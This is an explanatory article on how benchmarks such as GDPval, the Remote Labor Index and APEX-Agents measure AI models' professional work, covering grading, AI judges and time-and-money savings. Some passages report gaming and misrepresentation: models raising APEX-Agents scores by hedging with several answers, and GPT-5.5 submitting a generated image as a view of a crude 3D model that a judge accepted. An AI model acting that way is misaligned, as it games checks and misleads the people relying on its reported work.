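All of these benchmarks are one-shot tests, so the model can't discuss the work with anyone. In APEX-Agents, the model's instructions state that it cannot ask for help or clarification. This seems to leave out a substantial part of professional work. In a survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers by Vidgen and colleagues, meetings took 14% of their time and other communication another 13.5%, while the core work of the profession took only 47%. Some of the core work also involves other people. Consultants, for example, spend about a tenth of their core work time in contact with customers.

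People talk to each other at work partly to find out what needs doing. To test this part of the job, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them and struggled to work out the missing context.

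This experiment supports the suspicion that long, careful prompts spare the model some of the work. The size of the effect is unclear because the researchers gave the short prompts only to GPT-5. A professional might also have done worse without the missing details, or might have guessed most of them from experience. Professionals could usually also ask for the details.

Some of the context for a work task is never written down. For example, an experienced account manager may know that one client always wants delivery dates on the first page and that another will reject any quotation without a discount. GDPval leaves out this tacit knowledge, as well as tasks that require personal data. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects whose files need special software to open. It also removes personal information. Brand and Burnham suspect that this kind of cleaning makes the data simpler than it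 would be at work. They also point out that all three benchmarks separate the task from the company's policies, processes and strategy.

Some newer tests try to restore that context. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of business projects that run for several simulated weeks. It has 91 tasks in four projects, with thousands of files that include workplace chats, interview transcripts and papers for board meetings. But the model starts each task without seeing its own earlier work. For some later tasks, every model gets the same standard version of the earlier results. This keeps the comparison fair, but models don't have to deal with their own earlier mistakes.

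Tasks can also lose realism as they age. Brand and Burnham found in February 2026 that about 5% of GDPval tasks assumed a current date that had since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come. The professional had to make a forecast, but a model with web search can look up what happened, so it might win the comparison without being any better at forecasting. The share of such tasks can only grow unless OpenAI updates them. Turning off web access would stop models from searching for the outcome, but it would also spoil many GDPval tasks, because over half are research-based. Vidgen and colleagues could turn it off in APEX-Agents because each world contains every file the model needs.

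### Blind comparison by experts

The professionals who rank GDPval's unlabeled deliverables also write down their reasons. For the published results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, and three people graded each result:

220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons per model

At more than an hour each, that is about a year's full-time work to grade one model.

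The graders could sometimes guess which file came from which model. OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed models' names from the filenames but did not change the text.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often graders agreed. They gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie:

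agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

If one grader prefers the model's file and the other calls it a tie, they count as half in agreement. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on this measure.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two people who never opened the files would also agree quite often. Suppose each of them picks the model 40% of the time, the professional 50% and a tie 10%, at random. The expected agreement is:

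1 − (2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 51%

The experts were therefore about 20 percentage points better than chance. GDPval's win rates can still be useful, because random disagreement mostly averages out over 1,980 comparisons, and professionals can reasonably prefer different versions of a slide deck.

A bias that most graders share would not average out. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, with 47.6% of its work winning or tying. It stood out for layout and visual design, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A client who needs correct figures might have preferred GPT-5. Brand and Burnham say little is known about how OpenAI got graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearance.

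In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked models on tests that have correct answers, both by accuracy and by pairwise comparison. The two rankings agreed strongly, so graders' preferences seem to reflect more than style. However, most GDPval tasks have no answer key, and a correct ranking doesn't show how often the best model's work is good enough to use.

### Acceptance by a reasonable client

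The Remote Labor Index replaces the question of which file is better with whether a client would accept the AI's work. An evaluator reads the brief, opens the input files and compares the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. The evaluator then chooses one of three ratings, which amount to the following:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
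2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's.

Three people rate each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3.

Mazeika and colleagues told their evaluators to think like a reasonable client so that personal taste would matter less. But the scale doesn't fully separate whether a client would accept the work from how it compares with the freelancer's. If a logo is slightly worse than the freelancer's but the client would still happily pay for it, it's unclear whether it should get a 1 or a 2. If evaluators give such work a 1, the automation rate will be lower than the share of projects that clients would accept.

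Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each rating, with a limit of 20, although the projects had taken freelancers 29 hours. That much time was probably enough for the early models, whose faults were often obvious. About 18% of their deliverables included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One model produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This sounds far better than GDPval's 71%, but the two figures are not comparable, because nearly every deliverable in the Remote Labor Index was a failure. The best agent in the first study completed 2.5% of projects. If two people each accepted 2.5% of deliverables completely at random, they would still agree on almost all of them:

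0.975² + 0.025² = 95%

Evaluators had to justify each rating in writing, and the researchers audited every deliverable marked as a success, so the ratings were not guesses. But the 94.4% agreement is weak evidence of how well evaluators can judge borderline work. Better evidence comes from comparisons of two AI deliverables, in which evaluators could choose either one or call it a tie. They agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and picked opposite winners only 6% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, but think longer evaluations and more experienced evaluators could offset this.

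### Rubrics and chained criteria

A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria. For the stage plot, these might include whether the drummer has a speaker and whether the accordion has its connection box. Each is a question with a clear answer, so grading with a rubric is much easier to automate than an overall judgment.

Tasks in APEX-Agents have about four criteria on average, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash, which came first in the original study, passed 24% of tasks but met an average of 39.5% of the criteria. The second figure includes credit for unfinished work that a person could complete, so the pass rate is more relevant to someone who wants to use the work without checking it.

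JobBench gives partial credit, but only for complete chains of reasoning. Its tasks have 35.6 criteria on average, which Li and colleagues group into chains. Each chain *r* has a weight *w*, and *z* is 1 if the model meets every criterion in the chain and 0 if it misses any:

task score = Σ(*w*ᵣ × *z*ᵣ) / Σ*w*ᵣ

Suppose a reporter's task on water quality has three chains, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, with four criteria each. For the 3-point chain, the model has to find the legal limit for a pollutant, convert the measurements to the same unit, identify every town above the limit, and say which town is worst. It meets all the criteria in the task except that it misses one town:

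score with chains: (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 70%
share of criteria met: 11 / 12 = 92%

Chains keep a model from earning credit for a correct conclusion reached through wrong steps. They also magnify mistakes in the rubric, because one badly worded criterion can remove the credit for several good ones. Li and colleagues found that ambiguous wording was the main reason AI judges disagreed about the same answer, so they required each criterion to be precise enough for two graders to reach the same verdict. Only 71% of candidate tasks passed all their quality checks.

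Even a precise rubric covers only what its author thought to include. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. This was a particular problem in design, where it is hard to specify in advance what makes a design good.

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that invented facts were one of the main things that decided which of two otherwise thorough answers experts chose. A rubric can easily miss these, since its author can't list every false statement a model might make. For a new version of a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to add a separate check. One AI judge lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another tries to dismiss each accusation. If a serious accusation stands, the model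 gets no credit for the task, even if it met every criterion in the rubric.

### Beating a professional and meeting a client's need

GDPval compares a model's work with a file that one professional produced for the same request, so the win rate depends partly on the quality of that file. A model could beat a poor file with work that the client would also have rejected, or lose to an excellent one with work that any client would have been glad to have.

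Some requirements also become clear only when people use the work. A sales quotation with a neat layout and one wrong price might beat the expert's plainer version if the grader misses the error, but it could lose the company money on every unit sold. The stage plot needs to work for a venue's crew who have never met the band, but nobody sets up a stage from it in the test. A real client could also send the plot back with a correction, and would consider its price.

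Patwardhan and colleagues looked at how serious the model's losses were. They took a set of files with which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts to rate them:

| Rating | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The model's work was actually better | 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic | 3% |

"Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The 23% who preferred the model's work are another sign that graders often disagree.

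These ratings give a rough idea of how much the choice of question matters. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. If it lost the other 61% of comparisons, and the rated files were typical, then:

usable work: 39% + 61% × (23% + 48%) = 82%
catastrophic work: 61% × 3% = 1.8%

The same files could therefore give a score of 39% or 82%, depending on whether the standard is to beat a professional or to be acceptable. The higher score may be too generous, because nobody rated the severity of any errors in the winning files, and some of those files may also have contained serious ones.

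A catastrophic rate of 1.8%, or about one file in 55, may be tolerable for stage plots, which a technician can check before the show, but not for nursing care plans. The experts did not rate the professionals' files in the same way, so it is unclear whether the model was more dangerous than the people it would replace.

### When AI judges the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators have tried to automate it. OpenAI built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement was about 51% in the earlier example, so the automated grader's margin over chance was roughly three quarters of the experts' margin.

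The automated grader agreed less with people when it judged capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that AI models rate their own work more highly. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run only one programming language. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade.

The Remote Labor Index offers a clearer warning. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as much of four older models' work as people had, which was 3.3%. Then they tried it on two newer models:

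| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Across the 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and the judge accepted 43. So people rejected at least 28 of the deliverables that the judge accepted, or nearly two thirds.

The judge still ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.90 between its ranking and the human one (1 would be a perfect match). But a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that tripled every model's score would have a perfect correlation and still get every score wrong. This judge can help a developer tell whether a new model is better than the last one, but it can't show how much freelance work AI can do.

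The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to the difficulty of its job. To check a 3D project, the judge has to open it in the right program, rotate it and examine it as a client would. Current AI models are weak at using software in this way, so the judge has much the same limitations as the models it grades. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom as a view of its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this, and one that can't use the software reliably will accept the picture.

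This may also explain why the adjustment failed. The older models' bad work often looked bad, so a judge could reject most of it at a glance. If newer models improve the appearance of their work sooner than its substance, a level of strictness that worked for the older models will be too lenient for the newer ones.

AI judges are much more accurate on narrower questions. Vidgen and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 747 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, and the judge was right 98.5% of the time. Always answering "not met" would have been right only 72% of the time. Most answers in APEX-Agents are short written replies, and the judge only has to check whether each contains a particular fact or figure.

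A model must meet every criterion to pass a task, so small grading errors can add up. The judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that answers had met. If those errors were independent, a correct answer to a task with four criteria would pass only 0.981⁴ = 93% of the time. The problem seems smaller in practice, because the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own reference answers to the 480 tasks.

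Li and colleagues used a cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, as the judge for JobBench, and checked it against Claude Opus 4.5. The scores differed by less than 1%, and the cost of grading a full run fell from around $40 to $2 or less. This is good evidence that Grok can replace Opus as the judge, but weaker evidence that either agrees with people, since both could be wrong in the same way.

### Ratings without human work

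Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, which uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but compares models with each other instead of with professionals. Every model works in the same scaffold, with web search and a tool for running code. An AI judge then receives two models' files for the same task, randomly labeled A and B, and picks the better response. The judge for each comparison comes from a panel of three models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Early comparisons pair each model with a wide range of opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because comparing a very strong model with a very weak one provides little new information.

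The results become ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On the usual version of this scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The firm finds the ratings that best fit all the matches, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Its version of the formula also allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker file.

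Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so the firm has to fix one rating arbitrarily. It sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In the latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the formula gives it this chance of beating the DeepSeek model:

1 / (1 + 10^((1600 − 1866) / 400)) = 82%

Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with a rating of 1856, ten points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which would win 51% of matches between them. Both ratings have a margin of error of more than 25 points, so the true order of the two could easily be reversed.

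Using three judges spreads out any favoritism but doesn't remove it. If each judge gives higher scores to its own company's models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gain a little, while companies without a judge gain nothing. The effect can't be overwhelming, since models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, are in second and third place.

A rating of 1866 does not show whether the work is good enough for a client. The ratings would look the same even if every model produced unusable files, as long as some files were less bad than others. Brand and Burnham noted that the first version of GDPval-AA had this limitation too. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version used human professionals' work to anchor the scale, which let readers compare models with people. Version 2.1 replaced that anchor with the DeepSeek model.

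## From win rates to time and money saved

A manager deciding whether to have a model prepare a sales quotation needs to know how much time or money that would save. Besides the win rate, the saving depends on what the work costs now, how long it takes to check the model's version, and what happens when that version isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated all of these for GDPval's 220 public tasks.

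### The price of a task

GDPval prices a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The expert who wrote the task reports the hours, other experts from the occupation check them, and the wages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A five-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour is worth $200.

Half of the public tasks are worth $175 or less. The average is $398 because a few tasks are very long. The most valuable task in the full set is worth $32,029. These prices are probably lower than GDPval's experts would charge, since people with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median wage. The hours could be too high or too low.

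Patwardhan and colleagues base their savings analysis on averages of 404 minutes and $361 per task. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an average of 569 minutes (9.49 hours) for the same public set. Longer tasks leave more time to save, so this difference affects the estimated savings.

### One attempt, then repair

The calculation uses four quantities:

- *H* is the time a professional needs to do the task, 404 minutes on average.
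- *M* is the time the model needs, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- *R* is the time an expert needs to review the model's work, 109 minutes on average. It comes from software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it.
- *w* is the model's win rate, 39% for GPT-5.

By the simplest comparison, *H*/*M*, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional. It cost about 76 cents per task, which was 474 times cheaper. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the leading models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures cover only running time and billing, without any human involvement.

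Suppose instead that an expert runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expert always spends *M* + *R*, and spends a further *H* in the share of cases where the model fails, which is 1 − *w*:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H
= 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes
speed improvement = 404 / 360 = 1.12

So GPT-5 saves the expert 44 minutes on a task that takes almost seven hours. The same formula with dollars instead of minutes gives a cost improvement of 1.18 times.

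### Repeated attempts

An expert who rejects the first result could also run the model again. A second attempt is needed only if the first fails, which has a probability of 1 − *w*. A third is needed only if the first two fail, with a probability of (1 − *w*)². If the expert allows *n* attempts before doing the task by hand, the expected time is:

(M + R) × [1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + … + (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹] + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

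The series in brackets adds up to (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ) / *w*, so:

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With unlimited attempts, (1 − *w*)ⁿ shrinks to zero and the expected time becomes (*M* + *R*) / *w*. For GPT-5 this is 113.5 / 0.39 = 291 minutes, an improvement of 1.39 times. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, since two give an improvement of 1.21 times and five give 1.34.

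Patwardhan and colleagues report these results for four OpenAI models. They could not get comparable costs for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so the table leaves out Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their study.

| Model | Win rate | Speed: model alone | Speed: one attempt | Speed: unlimited attempts | Cost: model alone | Cost: one attempt | Cost: unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
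| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o compares best with the other models on its own time and cost, but worst when we include the time an expert spends checking its work. It takes little more than a minute per task, but seven in eight of its results fail. An expert who tries GPT-4o once, then does the task themselves if it fails, needs 464 minutes on average, an hour longer than working without it. Retrying until GPT-4o succeeded would take the expert almost 15 hours.

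### The break-even win rate and the limit set by review

A single attempt saves time if its expected time is less than *H*:

M + R + (1 − w) × H < H
w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 = 28%

The threshold is the same for any number of attempts. The formula for *n* attempts is a weighted average of (*M* + *R*) / *w* and *H*, so it is below *H* only if (*M* + *R*) / *w* is. Each further attempt saves time if the win rate is above 28% and adds time if it is below, so o4-mini, at 29.1%, barely breaks even. The threshold is slightly lower in dollars, at about 24%, because an average review costs $86.

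If *w* is 100%, the expert never has to redo anything, but every task still takes *M* + *R*:

404 / 113.5 = 3.6

Even a perfect model would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster if every result still needed 109 minutes of review. If GPT-5 responded instantly, the speedup from one attempt would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14 times, whereas halving the review time would raise it to 1.32 times.

Newer models show the same limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% and a speed more than 11 times that of professionals, which is much slower than GPT-5. If the model takes 37 minutes per task and review still takes 109 minutes, one attempt gives a speedup of 1.53 times. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, which would allow a speedup of at most 2.4 times even if the model took no time. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the newer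 GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews for the Remote Labor Index to take longer as AI work improves and its faults become less obvious. But an employer who trusted a model might check only some of its work. If an expert reviewed one result in five from a perfect model as fast as GPT-5, the average time would fall to 26 minutes, a speedup of about 15 times. Large savings therefore require a model reliable enough for people to safely skip most checks, and an average win rate can't establish that reliability.

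### How the assumptions affect the estimate

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the calculation for GPT-5.

| Assumption | Speed with one attempt |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.12× |
| Only clear wins count as successes (35.5%) | 1.08× |
| Acceptable work counts as a success even if it lost (about 82%) | 2.17× |
| Repairing failed work takes half as long as starting again | 1.71× |
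| The professional's own work also needs 109 minutes of review | 1.20× |
| Writing the request takes 30 minutes | 1.04× |
| The average task takes 9.49 hours | 1.24× |

**What counts as a success.** The published calculation probably counts ties as successes, although Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as the share of the model's files that graders rated better than the professional's. They use 39.0% for GPT-5, which is closer to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for wins and ties together than to the 35.5% rate for clear wins alone. Counting ties as failures would understate the saving, since nobody needs to redo work that is as good as a professional's.

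Counting ties as failures would make little difference for GPT-5, which seldom tied, but it would cut GPT-5.2's improvement from 1.53 to 1.16 times, since GPT-5.2 clearly won only 49.8% of the time.

Even with ties included, the test is stricter than most employers would be. The follow-up ratings suggest that most of the GPT-5 files that lost were still usable. If the expert uses all the usable ones, the model saves more than half the working time.

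The formula includes the full 404 minutes whenever the model fails, as though the expert threw the file away and started again. This understates the saving if part of the file is usable. For example, a sales quotation with one wrong price would take much less time to fix than to rewrite. METR's estimates for open-source software suggest that fixing an agent's submission takes about half as long as doing the original work.

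The published figures leave out work on both sides of the comparison. A supervisor may check a professional's quotation, or the professional may reread it. Leaving out that time, and treating the professional's work as always good enough, understates the model's advantage. The figures also leave out the time needed to write a clear request and collect the files, which overstates the advantage. GPT-5 saves only 44 minutes, so a request that took that long to prepare would cancel the whole saving.

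The 109-minute estimate of review time could be too high or too low. GDPval's graders had to read an unfamiliar request and compare the model's file with a professional's, while someone who assigned the task would already know what it required. But that person would have no finished version for comparison and might need longer to notice what was missing.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a failure. If reviewers wrongly accepted one in ten of the files that should fail, about 6% of all tasks would end with bad work going to the client. The calculated improvement would still rise from 1.12 to 1.20 times, because the expert would redo fewer files. Measuring only time can therefore make careless reviewing look like higher productivity.

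Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Their ratings imply that about 1.8% of GPT-5's results were harmful or dangerously wrong. Suppose a reviewer misses one in ten of these, and 0.18% of tasks end in catastrophe. One attempt with GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, so an average loss of around $30,000 per catastrophe would cancel the saving. Some mistakes by a nurse or lawyer could easily cost that much. The right comparison would subtract the catastrophes that professionals cause when they work alone, but GDPval has no figures for those.

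**Independent retries.** The formula gives the second attempt the same chance of success as the first. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too hard on the model, because a professional would improve the request after a failure and review the next version faster. However, a failure is also a sign that the task may be too difficult for the model. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the others:

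two attempts = 113.5 + 0.61 × 113.5 + 0.61 × 404 = 429 minutes

The expert would then be slower than without the model, whereas the published formula gives an improvement of 1.21 times for two attempts. The true figure is probably between the two, because in METR's software tests GPT-5 always failed on some tasks and only sometimes failed on others. The figures for unlimited attempts are therefore much less trustworthy than those for one attempt, and are probably too high unless the expert can work out why the model failed.

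**Averages across tasks.** The published results combine one average win rate with one average task length. But GDPval's win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, so the model fails most often where redoing the work takes the most time. Here is an example with two tasks, where review takes a quarter of the professional's time and the model's own time is negligible:

| | Professional's time | Win rate | Review | Expected repair | Total with the model |
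|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 2 hours | 60% | 0.5 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Long task | 10 hours | 20% | 2.5 hours | 8 hours | 10.5 hours |

The two tasks take 11.8 hours with the model and 12 hours without it, a saving of 12 minutes. Using the averages instead (a six-hour task, a 40% win rate and 1.5 hours of review) gives 1.5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.1 hours per task, or 10.2 hours for both, which overstates the saving as 1.8 hours.

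A sensible expert would use the model only for the short task and finish both in 11.3 hours. The published calculation assumes the expert tries the model on everything, so it understates the saving for people who know what the model is good at. New users who don't yet know this are likely to do worse than the formula predicts.

The size of the averaging error depends on the kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some jobs that take people hours.

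### Money measures in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses the prices that freelancers reported for their finished projects instead of calculating prices from wages. The average project cost $633 and took 29 hours, or about $22 an hour. GDPval's tasks average $361 and 404 minutes, or about $54 an hour. The two benchmarks contain different work, but a dollar of tasks clearly represents more hours of labor in the Remote Labor Index than in GDPval. Most of the freelance prices also date from the previous five years and are not adjusted for inflation, so they are somewhat low.

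Mazeika and colleagues define two measures in money. Dollars earned is the total price of the projects for which evaluators accepted the AI's work, out of a possible $143,991. Like the payouts in SWE-Lancer, it values the work at what people charged for it. The second measure, which they call autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of completing the same set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

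autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

If no AI completes a project, the project's AI cost counts as infinite, so the buyer pays the freelancer and saves nothing. The formula uses the cheapest successful attempt by any model, so autoflation describes all the tested models together. If the projects stay the same, adding another model can raise autoflation but never lower it.

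Both measures give expensive projects more weight, while the automation rate counts every project equally. Suppose a benchmark has four logos at $100 each and one animation at $1,600, for a total of $2,000. Model A completes only the logos, model B completes only the animation, and each successful AI deliverable costs $10.

| | Model A | Model B | Both models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 80% | 20% | 100% |
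| Dollars earned | $400 (20%) | $1,600 (80%) | $2,000 (100%) |
| Autoflation | 18% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| Percentage saving averaged over projects | 72% | 19.9% | 91.9% |

The last row uses the "Cost Savings" measure from the benchmark's leaderboard, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines as the percentage reduction in cost for each project, averaged across all projects. Model A is far ahead on this measure but far behind on autoflation, although both describe a fall in costs. A company that buys many logos would care more about Cost Savings, while one with a fixed budget for the whole set of projects would care more about autoflation.

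The first results of the Remote Labor Index show the same effect on a small scale:

| Agent | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more. All four agents completed a smaller share of the projects' total value than of their number, so they succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. These differences could easily change, because each agent completed only four to six projects. Some projects cost more than $10,000, and completing one of those would add about 7 percentage points to an agent's share of the total value but only 0.4 points to its automation rate. Wrongly accepting one project could badly distort the dollar figures, which is partly why Mazeika and colleagues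 audited every success.

Autoflation also omits the time spent reviewing the work and the money spent on failed attempts, both of which GDPval's formula includes. Omitting the money spent on failed attempts hardly mattered at first, when an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average. Since then, the Center for AI Safety has raised the budget to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which completed 15.8% of projects.

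A buyer can't know in advance which projects will be in that 15.8%. If every attempt used the full $150, each success would cost an average of 150 / 0.158 = $949, while autoflation would count only the $150 spent on the successful attempt. If every project also had the same chance of success, trying the model first would then save money only on projects priced above $949, even if review were free. Half of the projects in the benchmark cost $200 or less. The real figure is below $949 because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most runs finish below it.

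## How scores have changed and what drives them

Estimates of time and money saved go out of date quickly because the success rates behind them have risen greatly since autumn 2025. The table shows leading results on four benchmarks. Each measures something different, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Wins and ties against a professional | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (September 2025)<br>74%, GPT-5.2 Pro (by February 2026)<br>84.9%, GPT-5.5 (by mid-2026) |
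| Remote Labor Index | Automation rate | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025)<br>4.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 (by February 2026)<br>15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents, first version | Tasks passed on one attempt | 24%, Gemini 3 Flash (January 2026)<br>30%, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Tasks passed on one attempt | 68.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 (early September 2026)<br>75.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (later that autumn)<br>82.4%, Gemini 4 Argon (late 2026) |
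| GDPx | Overall score | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5 (November 1, 2026)<br>19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 26, 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham. Newer models rarely have a comparable figure. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPval-AA, but Artificial Analysis uses that test to rate models only against each other.

The Center for AI Safety's result for Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index amounts to 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, which differs by less than one project. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so today's best models would probably do better.

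Kan and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 came second on GDPx with 16.4%. The gap between first and second place equals about six of the 206 tasks, if all tasks count equally. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9%, the highest of any model from a company other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Comparing the pace of progress

Percentage points are a poor guide to which benchmark models are improving on faster. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-curve. The score barely moves while the benchmark is far too hard for the model, rises quickly when the two are well matched, and flattens out near 100%. A common S-curve is:

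score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On this curve, each equal gain in capability multiplies the odds of success, score / (1 − score), by the same factor. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 have results on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 38.8% | 84.9% | 46 | 9 |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | 6.25% | 5 | 4 |

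Progress on GDPval was about ten times as large as on the other benchmark in points, but only about twice as large in odds. Most of the apparent difference arises because the two benchmarks' scores are at different levels, and the same change in odds moves a score by fewer points when it is near 0% or 100%. The figures in the second row are rough because GPT-5 completed just four projects and the evaluators had improved their setup by the time they tested GPT-5.5.

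### Two versions of APEX-Agents

Scores on the two versions of APEX-Agents are not comparable. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they revised the benchmark after finding in July that models were raising their scores by hedging. The old grader checked only whether an answer contained the right fact, so a model that gave several alternatives had more chances to pass. Bankers don't usually hedge this way, by giving a client one valuation based on the median and another based on the mean and letting the client choose.

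In version 1.1, models are instructed not to hedge, and a new AI judge gives no credit for any criterion on which they do. Even with this warning, the penalty lowered some older models' scores by more than 20%. Bennett and colleagues also had experts check that every task has one correct answer that the model can find in its files. Mercor's dataset page, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, lists 240 tasks in 31 simulated projects, down from 480 in 33.

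The clearer tasks raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passed 68.6% of tasks on version 1.1. On the leaderboard for the first version, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, it scored 55.7% in investment banking and 65.4% in consulting. It wasn't among the top three entries in law, so it scored at most 66.5% there, and its average was at most 62.5% if the three professions count equally. That leaderboard ranks models by the share of criteria they meet, which can't be lower than the share of tasks they pass, so the revision raised the model's pass rate by at least six points despite the stricter judge.

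In the new version, Bennett and colleagues also ran each model four times on every task, which provides evidence about retries. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks all four times, the highest share of any model. Its pass rate on a single attempt was at most 65.8%, because it was not in the top five on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page and the fifth-placed model scored 65.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6 Astra would have passed all four on no more than 0.658⁴ = 19% of tasks. Its successes were instead concentrated on the same tasks, and on the other 43.7% its average success rate was at most 22%. Savings estimates that give each retry the same chance of success would be far too optimistic for this model.

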